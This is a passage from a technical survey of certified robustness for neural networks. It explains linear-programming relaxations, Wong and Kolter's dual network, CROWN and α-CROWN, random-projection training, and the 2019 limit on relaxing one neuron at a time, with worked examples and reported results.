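This time x₂ cancels, because the bounds are still functions of the inputs when they are added. The remaining error comes from the triangles. At the input (1, 0), both pre-activations equal 1 and both neurons output 1, but the triangles allow each to output 1.5. No tighter convex set exists for either neuron separately, so improving on the bound of 3 requires constraints on both neurons together, or a split into cases. More generally, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) notes that even the most accurate single-neuron relaxation is incomplete for general ReLU networks.

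### The linear program

For a full network, let c be a vector with 1 in the position of the correct class, −1 in the position of one rival, and zeros elsewhere. Then cᵀẑₖ is the margin against that rival. The method looks for the smallest value of cᵀẑₖ subject to these constraints:

- every coordinate of z₁ is within ε of the original input x;
- ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ zᵢ + bᵢ in every layer;
- z = ẑ for neurons that are always on, and z = 0 for those that are always off;
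- the three triangle inequalities hold for every unstable neuron.

All of them are linear, so this is a linear program. The score vectors that satisfy them form the convex outer polytope.

Verifiers still start from programs of this kind. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) describes a linear program that encloses each activation function between linear constraints built from pre-activation bounds. Like the 2017 program, it is sound but incomplete.

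Solving these programs directly is slow. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network has two convolutional layers with 3,136 and 1,568 ReLUs, followed by a layer of 100. With ten classes, each image needs nine programs, one for each incorrect class. Computing the pre-activation bounds by linear programming, as Ehlers did, takes two more for each ReLU after the first layer, or 3,336 per image. Training would repeat all of this for 60,000 images on every pass through the data, with slightly different weights each time.

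### The dual network

By weak duality, any feasible point of the dual problem gives a valid lower bound on the smallest margin. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through a modified copy of the network produces such a point. The pass starts at the output with νₖ = −c. At each layer it multiplies by the transposed weights,

ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀ νᵢ₊₁,

and then adjusts each neuron's entry according to the neuron's state:

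| State of the neuron | Value of ν |
|---|---|
| always off | 0 |
| always on | ν̂ |
| unstable, ν̂ positive | ν̂ · u/(u − ℓ) |
| unstable, ν̂ negative | ν̂ · α, for any α between 0 and 1 |

Evaluating the dual network is almost the same calculation as backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient. They differ only at unstable neurons, where backpropagation multiplies by either 0 or 1 and the dual network can use a factor in between.

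The lower bound on the margin is then

J = − Σ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ − xᵀν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓ · max(ν, 0),

where the first sum runs over the layers and the last one over the unstable neurons.

It is possible to check this formula without any duality theory, by working backwards from the scores. Because νₖ = −c, an upper limit on νₖᵀẑₖ is a lower limit on the margin with its sign reversed. Substituting Wₖ₋₁zₖ₋₁ + bₖ₋₁ for ẑₖ splits νₖᵀẑₖ into a constant, νₖᵀbₖ₋₁, and a weighted sum of neuron outputs, with the entries of ν̂ₖ₋₁ as the weights. The next step replaces each neuron's output with something linear in its pre-activation. For an unstable neuron with a positive weight, the upper line of the triangle gives

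ν̂z ≤ ν̂ · u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ) = νẑ − νℓ.

For a ReLU unit with a negative weight, the inequality z ≥ αẑ gives ν̂z ≤ νẑ. This inequality holds for every α between 0 and 1 because z is at least ẑ and at least 0, so it is at least any weighted average of the two. This leaves a weighted sum of pre-activations, and the same two steps apply to the previous layer. The process ends at the input with ν̂₁ᵀ(x + δ), which is at most xᵀν̂₁ + ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ for an ℓ∞ perturbation δ of size up to ε. Collecting the leftover constants and reversing the sign gives J.

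The backward pass in effect replaces the network with a linear function. The terms with b and x give its value at the original input, apart from the offsets of the upper lines, and the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the most that a perturbation can change that value. This last term has the same form as Lε in a Lipschitz certificate, with ν̂₁ in place of the steepest gradient.

The last sum comes from the relaxation. Since ℓ is negative for an unstable neuron, each one with a positive ν lowers J by ν|ℓ|. If no neuron is unstable over the ball, the sum disappears, the network is linear there, and ν̂₁ is the margin's gradient with its sign reversed. J then equals the smallest margin over the ball.

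The formula also reproduces the 3 from the two-neuron example. The largest output is minus the smallest value of the negated output, so c = −1 and ν₃ = 1. Both output weights are 1, which gives ν̂₂ = (1, 1). Both neurons are unstable with u/(u − ℓ) = 2/4, so ν₂ = (½, ½). Multiplying by the transposed first-layer weights gives

ν̂₁ = (½ + ½, ½ − ½) = (1, 0).

The network has no constants b, the centre of the ball is (0, 0) and ε is 1. The first two terms are therefore zero, and

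J = −1 · (1 + 0) + (−2)(½) + (−2)(½) = −3.

The negated output is never below −3, so the output never exceeds 3. This matches the bound from the linear program.

### The choice of α

In that calculation every weight was positive, so α played no part. It matters for the opposite question, how small the output can get. The true answer is 0, since ReLUs are never negative. Now c = 1, ν₃ = −1 and ν̂₂ = (−1, −1). With the same α for both neurons, ν₂ = (−α, −α), ν̂₁ = (−2α, 0) and

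J = −2α.

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound, but the bounds differ in tightness. Setting α to 1 gives −2, ½ gives −1, and 0 gives the exact answer.

Maximising J over every α in the network gives the best bound. Wong and Kolter instead fixed α = u/(u − ℓ) for each unstable neuron. In the example, this makes α equal to ½ and gives a lower bound of −1, one unit below the best bound.

In return the calculation becomes much simpler. With this choice, an unstable neuron multiplies ν̂ by the same factor whether ν̂ is positive or negative. The backward pass is then linear, and at every layer

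νᵢ = Dᵢ ν̂ᵢ,

where Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1 or u/(u − ℓ). On a plot of the ReLU, the fixed choice puts the lower line parallel to the upper one.

### Pre-activation bounds, layer by layer

J depends on ℓ and u for every hidden neuron, and the same formula supplies them. For a neuron in the first hidden layer with weights w and constant b, the bounds are

wᵀx + b ± ε‖w‖₁.

The first-layer bounds are exact because the input has not yet passed through a nonlinearity. Each neuron in the second hidden layer can be treated as the output of a shorter network. Setting c = 1 gives a lower bound on its pre-activation and c = −1 gives an upper bound, and both calculations need only the first-layer bounds. The third layer then uses the bounds from the first two, and so on up to the scores. Each step is valid as long as the earlier bounds are.

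Because the dual network is linear, reversing the sign of c reverses the sign of every ν, so one pass gives both the lower and the upper bound. A matrix can also hold the ν's of all the neurons in a layer. To move one layer deeper, the algorithm multiplies the matrices it already has by DᵢWᵢᵀ instead of starting a new backward pass. A single sweep from the input to the scores therefore computes all the pre-activation bounds and, at the end, J for every rival class.

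A loose early bound can make a stable neuron count as unstable. Suppose the two-neuron network continues, and the next neuron's pre-activation is 2.5 minus the output. Its true range is 0.5 to 2.5, so this neuron is always on. The dual formula bounds the output between −1 and 3, which puts the pre-activation between −0.5 and 3.5. The neuron is then treated as unstable and gets a triangle it does not need, which loosens every later bound.

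Intervals, the crudest method, would give −1.5 to 2.5. This lower limit is looser than the one from the fixed α, but the upper limit is tighter. Because both methods give valid limits, a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter limit on each side, here −0.5 and 2.5.

### Other norms

Using a different norm ball changes only the steps that involve the perturbation directly. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, state the general form, in which the dual norm of ν̂₁ replaces its ℓ1 norm. For an ℓ2 ball, the dual norm is also the ℓ2 norm. The first-layer bounds change in the same way and affect all later layers through the triangles.

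If the inputs in the two-neuron example lie in a disc of radius 1 instead of a square, each pre-activation ranges from −√2 to √2 instead of from −2 to 2. The slope u/(u − ℓ) is still ½ and ν̂₁ is still (1, 0), so J = −1 − √2, and the bound on the output is about 2.41. The interval bound is 2√2, or about 2.83, and the true maximum is still 2.

### Training on the bound

Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label. Robust training would ideally lower the worst loss over the norm ball, but computing that exactly is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at a point that an attack such as PGD finds. This is a lower bound on the worst loss, so making it small does not guarantee that the worst loss is small. Wong and Kolter instead minimise an upper bound on the worst loss.

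They compute J against every rival at once and feed −J into the loss in place of the scores. The entry for the correct class is 0, and each rival's entry is an upper bound on its score minus the correct class's score. This gives an upper bound for any loss that increases with the rivals' scores and does not change when the same number is added to all scores. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has both properties.

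For the earlier scores of 7, 5 and 1, with margins of 2 and 6, the cross-entropy is

ln(1 + e⁻² + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.13.

If computing J proves that the margins over the two rival classes stay above 1 and 4 throughout the ball, the loss stays below ln(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.33. Training reduces this upper bound. The bound is also pessimistic in another way, because it combines the worst case for each rival even if no single perturbation produces both worst cases.

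All the steps from the weights to J are ordinary network operations, so standard deep learning software can differentiate the bound. The gradient also passes through the pre-activation bounds, which depend on the weights. Training can therefore lower the robust loss either by making the network more robust or by making the same robustness easier to prove, for instance by moving pre-activations away from zero so that the neurons are stable.

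### Checking an input at test time

The same bound works when no label is available. Suppose a network receives an image that an attacker may have altered by up to ε. The method computes J for the predicted class against every other class. If all the values are positive, the network predicts the same class for every image within ε of the received one. This includes the unaltered image, so the alteration did not change the prediction. Any image whose predicted class an attacker has changed must therefore fail the test, so the test has no false negatives.

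The check has false positives, since harmless images also fail it when they lie near a decision boundary or when the bound is too loose. On the clean MNIST test images, Wong and Kolter's network has 1.80% test error and a certified error bound of 5.82%, which counts every image that the network misclassifies or cannot certify. The check therefore flags 4.02% of all the images even though the network classifies them correctly, plus any misclassified images that also fail.

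An attacker can cause more false alarms by moving an image towards a boundary without crossing it.

### Experiments

Wong and Kolter first tried the method on points in a plane. They drew 12 random points at least 0.16 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so that boxes of radius 0.08 around them did not overlap, and gave each point a random label. An ordinarily trained network learned a boundary that cut through some of the boxes, while the robustly trained one provably classified every box correctly.

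They then trained two networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, HAR and SVHN, one with the ordinary loss and one with the robust loss. Fashion-MNIST consists of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. HAR contains measurements from smartphone motion sensors, labelled with what the wearer was doing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. For each network they measured the test error, the error under a PGD attack, and the certified bound on the error under any ℓ∞ attack of size ε. The table gives their results.

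| Dataset | ε | Training | Test error | Error under PGD | Certified error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
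| SVHN | 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

For SVHN, the text of the paper gives slightly different figures from its table, with 34.52% error under PGD and a bound of 42.09%.

The method certified none of the test images at ε = 0.1 for the ordinary MNIST network, although PGD found no adversarial example for about 18% of them. Robust training lowered the upper bound on error under attack to 5.82% and raised the ordinary test error by less than one percentage point. Training took about five hours on one GPU. The semidefinite certificate that Raghunathan and colleagues published around the same time gave a bound of 34.77% at the same radius, on a different MNIST network.

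The other datasets were harder. On Fashion-MNIST, robust training more than doubled the ordinary test error, from 9.36% to 21.73%. On SVHN, the error bound exceeded 40% even though the radius, 0.01, was a tenth of the one used for MNIST. The gap between the PGD error and the error bound was 0.38 percentage points on HAR and about 7 points on SVHN.

### How tight the bound was

For the MNIST network, the true error under attack lies somewhere between 4.11%, where PGD succeeded, and 5.82%, where the proof failed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, settled the matter with a complete verifier. They gave each unstable ReLU an extra variable a that must equal 0 or 1, and the constraints

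z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ ua, z ≤ ẑ − ℓ(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces z to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces z to equal ẑ, so this describes the ReLU exactly. If a can also take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle. The exact problem and the convex one therefore differ only in whether a has to be a whole number.

The exact error was 4.38%. With 10,000 test images, this means that PGD missed adversarial examples for 27 images and the convex bound failed to certify 144 robust images. The triangles may not account for all of those failures, because Tjeng and colleagues considered only perturbed images with pixel values between 0 and 1, whereas J covers the whole box, including points that are not valid images.

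The gap widens at larger radii. Tjeng and colleagues also examined networks with the same architecture that had been through robust training at each of three larger values of ε:

| ε | Error under PGD | Exact error | Convex bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At ε = 0.4, nearly 10% of the test images have adversarial examples that PGD doesn't find, and the convex bound fails to certify another 13.5% that are robust.

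These networks were all trained against the bound, which is much looser on networks trained without it. On a set of small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example with the radii that several incomplete methods, including Wong and Kolter's, could certify. In the ℓ∞ norm, the largest certified radius was less than half the exact distance.

The number of unstable neurons partly explains the difference. At ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, trained on the convex bound, had on average about 121 unstable ReLUs per image, out of 4,804. A network with the same architecture trained on PGD examples had about 546. Its error under PGD was almost the same, at 4.10%, but even the exact verifier timed out on some images and could prove only that the error was at most 7.21%. The exact verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image on Wong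 and Kolter's network, compared with 136 seconds on the PGD-trained network.

### Why the cost grows

One pass through the dual network takes about as long as one pass through the original, but Wong and colleagues explain that the number of passes makes the computation slow. Some parts of J take little computation. The term with b, for instance, only requires sending one vector per layer through the dual network, because it is a plain sum, so contributions from different neurons can be added together along the way.

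This is not possible for the terms ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ and Σ ℓ · max(ν, 0). The ℓ1 norm adds up absolute values, which must be taken before the entries are added together. The algorithm must therefore compute how each input coordinate affects each neuron it is bounding, and how each unstable neuron affects every neuron in later layers. This requires one pass for every input coordinate and one for every unstable neuron.

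An MNIST image has 784 input coordinates and the second convolutional layer has 1,568 neurons, so ν̂₁ for that layer alone has about 1.2 million entries. If 1,000 neurons in the first layer are unstable, they add another 1.6 million. The same architecture applied to CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs and 2,048 neurons in the second layer, so ν̂₁ for that layer grows to 6.3 million entries. These counts are for one image, and training has to store such matrices for a whole batch to compute the gradient.

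Doubling the width of every hidden layer doubles the number of neurons to bound and, if the same proportion is unstable, the number of passes. In the worst case, computation therefore grows with the square of the number of hidden units, whereas in ordinary training it grows in proportion to the work of a single pass. Wong and colleagues replaced the exact sums with estimates from random projections during training, which made larger networks practical and helped lower the certified MNIST error at ε = 0.1 from 5.8% to 3.1%.

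## 2018 to 2020: linear bounds for other activations and larger networks

Wong and Kolter's dual network handles only ReLUs, and training with it becomes slow for large networks. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers extended the method to other activations and found faster ways to train with it. Many also dropped duality and described the calculation directly as linear bound propagation.

### Two lines for each activation

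Linear bound propagation takes the pre-activation bounds ℓ and u of each neuron and encloses the activation σ between two lines over that range:

s_L ẑ + t_L ≤ σ(ẑ) ≤ s_U ẑ + t_U.

To bound a margin from below, the method substitutes these lines backwards from the scores to the input, as in the previous section's check of the dual formula. It uses the lower line for each neuron whose output has a positive weight, and the upper line for each neuron whose output has a negative weight. At the input, it has a vector a and a constant t for which

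margin(x + δ) ≥ aᵀ(x + δ) + t

for every perturbation δ in the ball. The smallest value of the right-hand side is aᵀx + t − ε‖a‖, using the dual norm for ‖a‖. For an upper bound, the two lines swap roles. The same procedure supplies the pre-activation bounds, layer by layer.

Salman and colleagues show that this substitution and the dual calculation also agree for other activations if both use the same lines. They call both methods greedy because each picks the worst line for every neuron separately. According to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, under mild conditions the substitution gives the same bound as a linear program with those two lines for each neuron. The greedy choices therefore don't loosen the bound. For a ReLU, the bound is looser than the triangle's because it uses one lower line instead of two.

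### The slope of the lower line

For an unstable ReLU, the standard methods all use the top side of the triangle as the upper line. The lower line is sẑ, where s can be any number from 0 to 1, and the methods differ in how they choose s.

| Slope s of the lower line | Methods |
|---|---|
| u/(u − ℓ), the same as the upper line | Fast-Lin, DeepZ |
| 1 if u ≥ \|ℓ\|, otherwise 0 | CROWN, DeepPoly |
| any value from 0 to 1 | the general dual of Wong and Kolter |

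Wong and Kolter's own algorithm fixes s at u/(u − ℓ), so it computes the same layer-by-layer bounds as Fast-Lin. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* notes this match and gives computational efficiency as the reason for choosing this value. The region between two parallel lines over the range from ℓ to u is a parallelogram, which is a zonotope, a convex shape formed by adding line segments. DeepZ passes zonotopes through the network, and Salman and colleagues report that its bounds are numerically identical to Fast-Lin's. DeepPoly's bounds likewise match CROWN's, although DeepPoly and DeepZ also account for rounding errors.

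CROWN comes from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Its rule for s minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is

sℓ²/2 + (1 − s)u²/2.

This expression is linear in s, so its minimum is at 0 or 1. If ℓ = −1 and u = 3, the area is 0.5 for s = 1, 1.5 for the parallel line, and 4.5 for s = 0.

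On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the rule raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 26%, from Fast-Lin's 0.00134 to 0.00169, which is still less than half of one brightness step. On a four-layer MNIST network, the gain was 21%. CROWN took about twice as long as Fast-Lin, as expected, because Fast-Lin's parallel lines let it use a single set of coefficients a for both the upper and the lower bound, while CROWN needs a set for each.

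Both methods did far better on that network than Fast-Lip, the gradient bound, which certified a radius of only 0.00008. The order can reverse on shallow networks. On a two-layer MNIST network in the ℓ1 norm, Fast-Lip certified an average radius of 5.10, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for a method based on linear programming.

A smaller area does not guarantee a better final bound. Suppose the two neurons of the earlier example have pre-activations x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 and x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, so that each ranges from −1.5 to 2.5. CROWN's rule sets both slopes to 1, so the lower bound on the output is the minimum of 2x₁ + 1, which is −1. The parallel lines have slope 0.625 and give a lower bound of −0.625. A slope of 0 leaves the largest area of the three but gives the exact minimum, 0.

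Parallel lines also remain useful where branching is slow. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a cryptographic protocol that lets the owner of a network and the owner of an input compute a certificate together without sharing the weights or the input. A run takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection.

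### Lines for sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and tanh are S-shaped. Both curve upwards (are convex) below zero and curve downwards (are concave) above it. CROWN chooses its lines according to where the pre-activation range lies:

- If the range is above zero, the upper line is a tangent at any point in the range, and the lower line is the chord that joins the two ends of the curve.
- If the range is below zero, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one.
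- If the range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again at a point above zero. The lower line passes through the right end and touches the curve at a point below zero.

In the last case, a binary search finds the point where the line touches the curve. If that point would lie outside the range, CROWN uses the chord instead. For a tanh neuron with pre-activation between −1 and 2, the upper line is about 0.82ẑ + 0.05 and touches the curve at about ẑ = 0.46. The lower line has a slope of about 0.58 and touches the curve at about ẑ = −0.77.

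Certifying these networks took about 20% longer than certifying ReLU networks of the same size. On three-layer MNIST networks, the average ℓ∞ radius was 0.026 for ReLU, 0.021 for sigmoid and 0.012 for tanh. The networks were trained separately, so the differences may come from their weights as well as from the looseness of the bounding lines.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing some of the lines with parabolas, which can follow the activation more closely. The bound then has no closed formula, and finding it requires optimising over the ball. They chose the parabolas so that this optimisation problem is convex.

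### Tuning the slopes

α-CROWN, which Kaidi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. It computes the lower bound on the margin and its gradient with respect to every slope, then moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, keeping each between 0 and 1. In the two-neuron example with the added 0.5, the lower bound is −s if both neurons share the slope s. Gradient ascent therefore lowers s to 0 and finds the exact answer. Every slope along the way gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

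If the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, tuning the slopes cannot produce a better bound than the triangle linear program. But α-CROWN can also tune the slopes used to compute the pre-activation bounds of earlier layers. In the previous section, a neuron whose pre-activation was 2.5 minus the output of the original two-neuron network had computed bounds of −0.5 and 3.5. Changing the two lower slopes from ½ to 0 reduces the upper bound to 2.5, which reduces the area of the neuron's triangle from 0.875 to 0.625. The final bound can then be better than that of a linear program built from the original triangles. β-CROWN later combined this tuning with branch-and-bound.

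Tuning requires a whole family of valid lines for each activation, which researchers used to derive by hand. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, released in June 2026, gives a general recipe called SLiR. For any slope m, the line mẑ + b lies above the activation f if

b = max over ẑ from ℓ to u of f(ẑ) − mẑ.

The optimiser can therefore choose m freely, and the formula gives an offset that keeps the line valid. The maximum occurs at an end of the interval or where the slope of f equals m. For the tanh neuron above, m = 0.5 gives b = 0.27. This line is lower than CROWN's at ẑ = 2 (1.27 instead of 1.69) but higher at ẑ = −1 (−0.23 instead of −0.76). Which line is better depends on the rest of the network.

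For tanh and the sigmoid, a formula gives the points where the slope equals m. Other activations, including some smooth ones used in recent language and vision models, have no such formula. SLiR encloses each of these curves once between two chains of straight segments, one provably above the curve and one provably below, and computes the offsets from the segments' endpoints. It needs only a Lipschitz constant for the activation. In the experiments, SLiR verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as the best existing methods. For the activations that SLiR and α-CROWN both support, the relaxations take 154 lines of code in SLiR and 1,340 in α-CROWN.

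### General computation graphs

Many modern networks also connect layers that are not adjacent. A residual network, for example, has skip connections that add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. In 2018, Wong and colleagues extended the dual network to such designs by deriving a dual operation for each type of layer, which lets a program assemble the dual network automatically. The skip connections remain in the dual network but run in the opposite direction.

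auto_LiRPA, a software library that Xu and colleagues released in 2020, does the same for linear bound propagation on general computation graphs. A computation graph records a network as a set of operations and the values that flow between them. For each type of operation, the library has a rule that converts linear bounds in terms of its output into linear bounds in terms of its inputs. It starts from the network's output and applies these rules backwards, in the same way that automatic differentiation computes gradients. Where several paths lead back to the same value, it adds their coefficients. If a skip connection contributes 2z to a lower bound and the layers it bypasses contribute −0.5z, for instance, the bound contains 1.5z. A user can therefore certify a new architecture without deriving its bounds by hand, provided the library has a rule for every operation.

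### The number of passes

A verifier can compute linear bounds with one backward pass for each neuron it has to bound, or two if the upper and lower lines have different slopes. Wong and Kolter's small MNIST network has 1,668 ReLUs after the first layer, whose bounds are immediate, and nine margins. The work for one image at one radius is then:

| Method | Work for one image |
|---|---|
| intervals | about 2 forward passes |
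| linear bounds, parallel lines | 1,677 backward passes |
| linear bounds, different slopes | 3,345 backward passes |
| exact linear program | 3,345 linear programs |

Interval bound propagation uses one pass for the centres of the ranges and one for their half-widths. Salman and colleagues describe it as the extreme case of linear bound propagation, which substitutes back through only one layer before replacing the bounds with numbers. Its speed later made it useful for training.

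For m layers of n neurons, linear bounds take time proportional to m²n³, compared with mn² for an ordinary forward pass. Tuning the slopes multiplies this time by the number of gradient steps. A linear programming solver repeats its steps until it converges, so it has no fixed number of passes. On a two-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image and certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, while the linear programming method took 20.8 seconds and certified 0.034. Salman and colleagues used a cluster of 1,000 nodes to solve a linear program for every neuron, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. They also proved a limit that applies to every method that relaxes one neuron at a time, including these exact solutions.

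*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves a limit on how tight fast methods can be. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 radius within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true one for every ReLU network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

### Random projections

Training repeats the bound calculation for every batch of images, so Wong and colleagues looked for a way to avoid most of the passes it requires. The terms that are slow to compute are ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ and Σ ℓ · max(ν, 0).

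Their solution uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If R₁, R₂ and so on are independent standard Cauchy variables, the sum Σ vᵢRᵢ has the same distribution as ‖v‖₁R, where R is also standard Cauchy. For v = (3, −4), for example, 3R₁ − 4R₂ has the same distribution as 7R. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy variable has median 1, so the median of |Σ vᵢRᵢ| over many draws estimates ‖v‖₁.

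Each draw takes one pass of a random vector through the dual network's linear operations, so fifty draws can replace the 784 passes needed for the pixels of an MNIST image. The other slow term can be rewritten using the identity max(ν, 0) = (|ν| + ν)/2. The same method then estimates the sum of the absolute values, and one extra pass adds up the ν terms. For ℓ2 balls, the method uses normally distributed random vectors.

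With a fixed number of draws, computation grows linearly with the number of hidden units instead of quadratically. Ten draws were enough to train the small MNIST network to about the same error as the exact bound, in less than a minute per pass through the data. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate took less than a second for 4.2 million.

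The estimate cannot certify an image, because the median can fall below the true ℓ1 norm and make J too large, and a positive value then does not prove robustness. This matters little during training, where the aim is only to find good weights. To certify an image afterwards, the verifier can compute J exactly, which takes less memory than it would during training because it no longer has to store gradients.

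If even that is too slow, a different estimator gives a certificate that holds with high probability. It takes the geometric mean of the draws and inflates it to make underestimates rare. A certificate for the small MNIST network depends on 6,572 such estimates, none of which can be too low. Wong and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence requires taking the largest of ten independent estimates each time, with 200 draws per estimate and an inflation of about 28%. The remaining 1% is the chance that the random draws make an estimate too low, and it does not depend on what the attacker does.

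### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues used 50 projections to train networks of three sizes. On CIFAR-10, the small network has 6,244 hidden units and the residual network has 107,496. The table gives some of their results for single networks under ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Dataset | ε | Network | Test error | Certified error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | small | 1.37% | 4.99% |
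| MNIST | 0.1 | large | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | small | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | small | 38.91% | 52.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | residual | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | small | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | residual | 71.33% | 78.22% |

The best earlier bound for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 80%, so 46.11% was a large improvement. But at 8/255, the residual network misclassified 71% of the images even without an attack. It had 17 times as many hidden units as the small network, yet its error bound was only one percentage point lower. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ in the training loss, which penalises large weights so strongly that many of the network's filters shrink to zero, leaving much of its capacity unused. They also found that batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales pre-activations during training, loosens the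 bound because it moves pre-activations towards zero, where ReLUs are unstable.

To use more capacity, they trained cascades of networks. The first network trains on all the images, and each later one trains only on the images the earlier networks could not certify. At test time, the cascade returns the prediction of the first network that can certify its own answer. The cascades lowered the reported error bound to 3.13% on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and to 36.41% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary test error rose from 31.72% to 35.93%.

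Mangal and colleagues showed in 2022 that the cascade figures are not valid bounds on the error under attack. Suppose the first network cannot certify an image and the second certifies it as a 3. A slightly altered image might lie further from the first network's decision boundary, and the first network might then certify it as an 8. The cascade's answer would change from 3 to 8 even though the second network's certificate is correct. The 3.1% quoted earlier for MNIST comes from a cascade, and the best bound for a single network in these experiments is 3.67%.

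## 2019: the limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Fast-Lin, CROWN and the dual network differ mainly in the lines they use to bound each activation. In 2019, Salman and colleagues proved that a better choice of lines can improve all these methods only up to a shared limit. They then computed that limit on trained networks to see how far it is from the true answer.

### The tightest relaxation of a layer

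The result covers any method that treats the linear layers exactly and bounds each activation σ on [ℓ, u] with a convex function below and a concave function above. The optimal layer-wise relaxation uses the highest such convex function and the lowest such concave function, which together bound the convex hull of the activation's graph.

For an unstable ReLU, this hull is the triangle. For tanh over a range that includes zero, each boundary is partly straight and partly curved. The upper boundary follows CROWN's upper line until that line touches the curve, then follows the curve.

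"Optimal" here refers to one layer whose pre-activations can lie anywhere between their separate bounds. The smallest convex set for a whole network is generally smaller than the set obtained by relaxing each layer separately. The smaller set would give the exact maximum of 2 in the two-neuron example from the dual-network section, where the triangles give 3, but computing it is as hard as exact verification.

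### One ceiling for primal and dual methods

Minimising the margin over a relaxation is the primal problem. Let P be the smallest true margin over the norm ball, P_opt the smallest margin that the optimal relaxation allows, and D_opt the best lower bound from the dual of that relaxation. Weak duality gives D_opt ≤ P_opt. Salman and colleagues proved strong duality:

D_opt = P_opt.

The best dual point therefore gives exactly the same bound as the relaxation. Strong duality also holds for looser layer-wise relaxations, provided their bounding functions have finite Lipschitz constants.

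The textbook proof of strong duality needs a point that strictly satisfies every inequality, and a network may have no such point. For example, a neuron with zero weights and a constant of −1 always has a pre-activation of −1. If its computed bounds are −1 and 1, the triangle has zero height there and the output must be 0. Salman and colleagues instead showed that a small change to the constraints changes the minimum by at most a proportional amount, which is enough to prove strong duality.

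Dvijotham and colleagues had proposed a different dual in 2018, taken from the original problem with its exact activations. Its best bound, D, involves no triangles, so it might seem able to exceed P_opt. They showed that for ReLUs it cannot, and Salman and colleagues extended the result to other activations, including sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over separate patches:

D = D_opt.

Combining the two equalities gives

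D = D_opt = P_opt ≤ P.

The reason is that a dual problem moves the equations connecting the layers into the objective, each with a multiplier. Each neuron then contributes a separate term, the minimum over ẑ from ℓ to u of

μẑ − λσ(ẑ),

where μ and λ are the multipliers. This expression is linear in the pair (ẑ, σ(ẑ)), and a linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the curve's convex hull. Replacing the ReLU's graph with the triangle therefore leaves every term unchanged.

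In the two-neuron example, with a multiplier of ½ on each pre-activation, each neuron contributes the largest value of ReLU(ẑ) − ẑ/2 for ẑ between −2 and 2, which is 1. The inputs contribute the largest value of ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) = x₁, which is also 1. The total is 3, the same as with the triangles, and no other multipliers give a smaller upper bound.

The limit applies to Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, which work on the primal problem, and to Wong and Kolter's dual network. If P_opt uses the tightest pre-activation bounds the relaxation allows, the limit also applies to α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes used to compute those bounds.

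### Computing the ceiling

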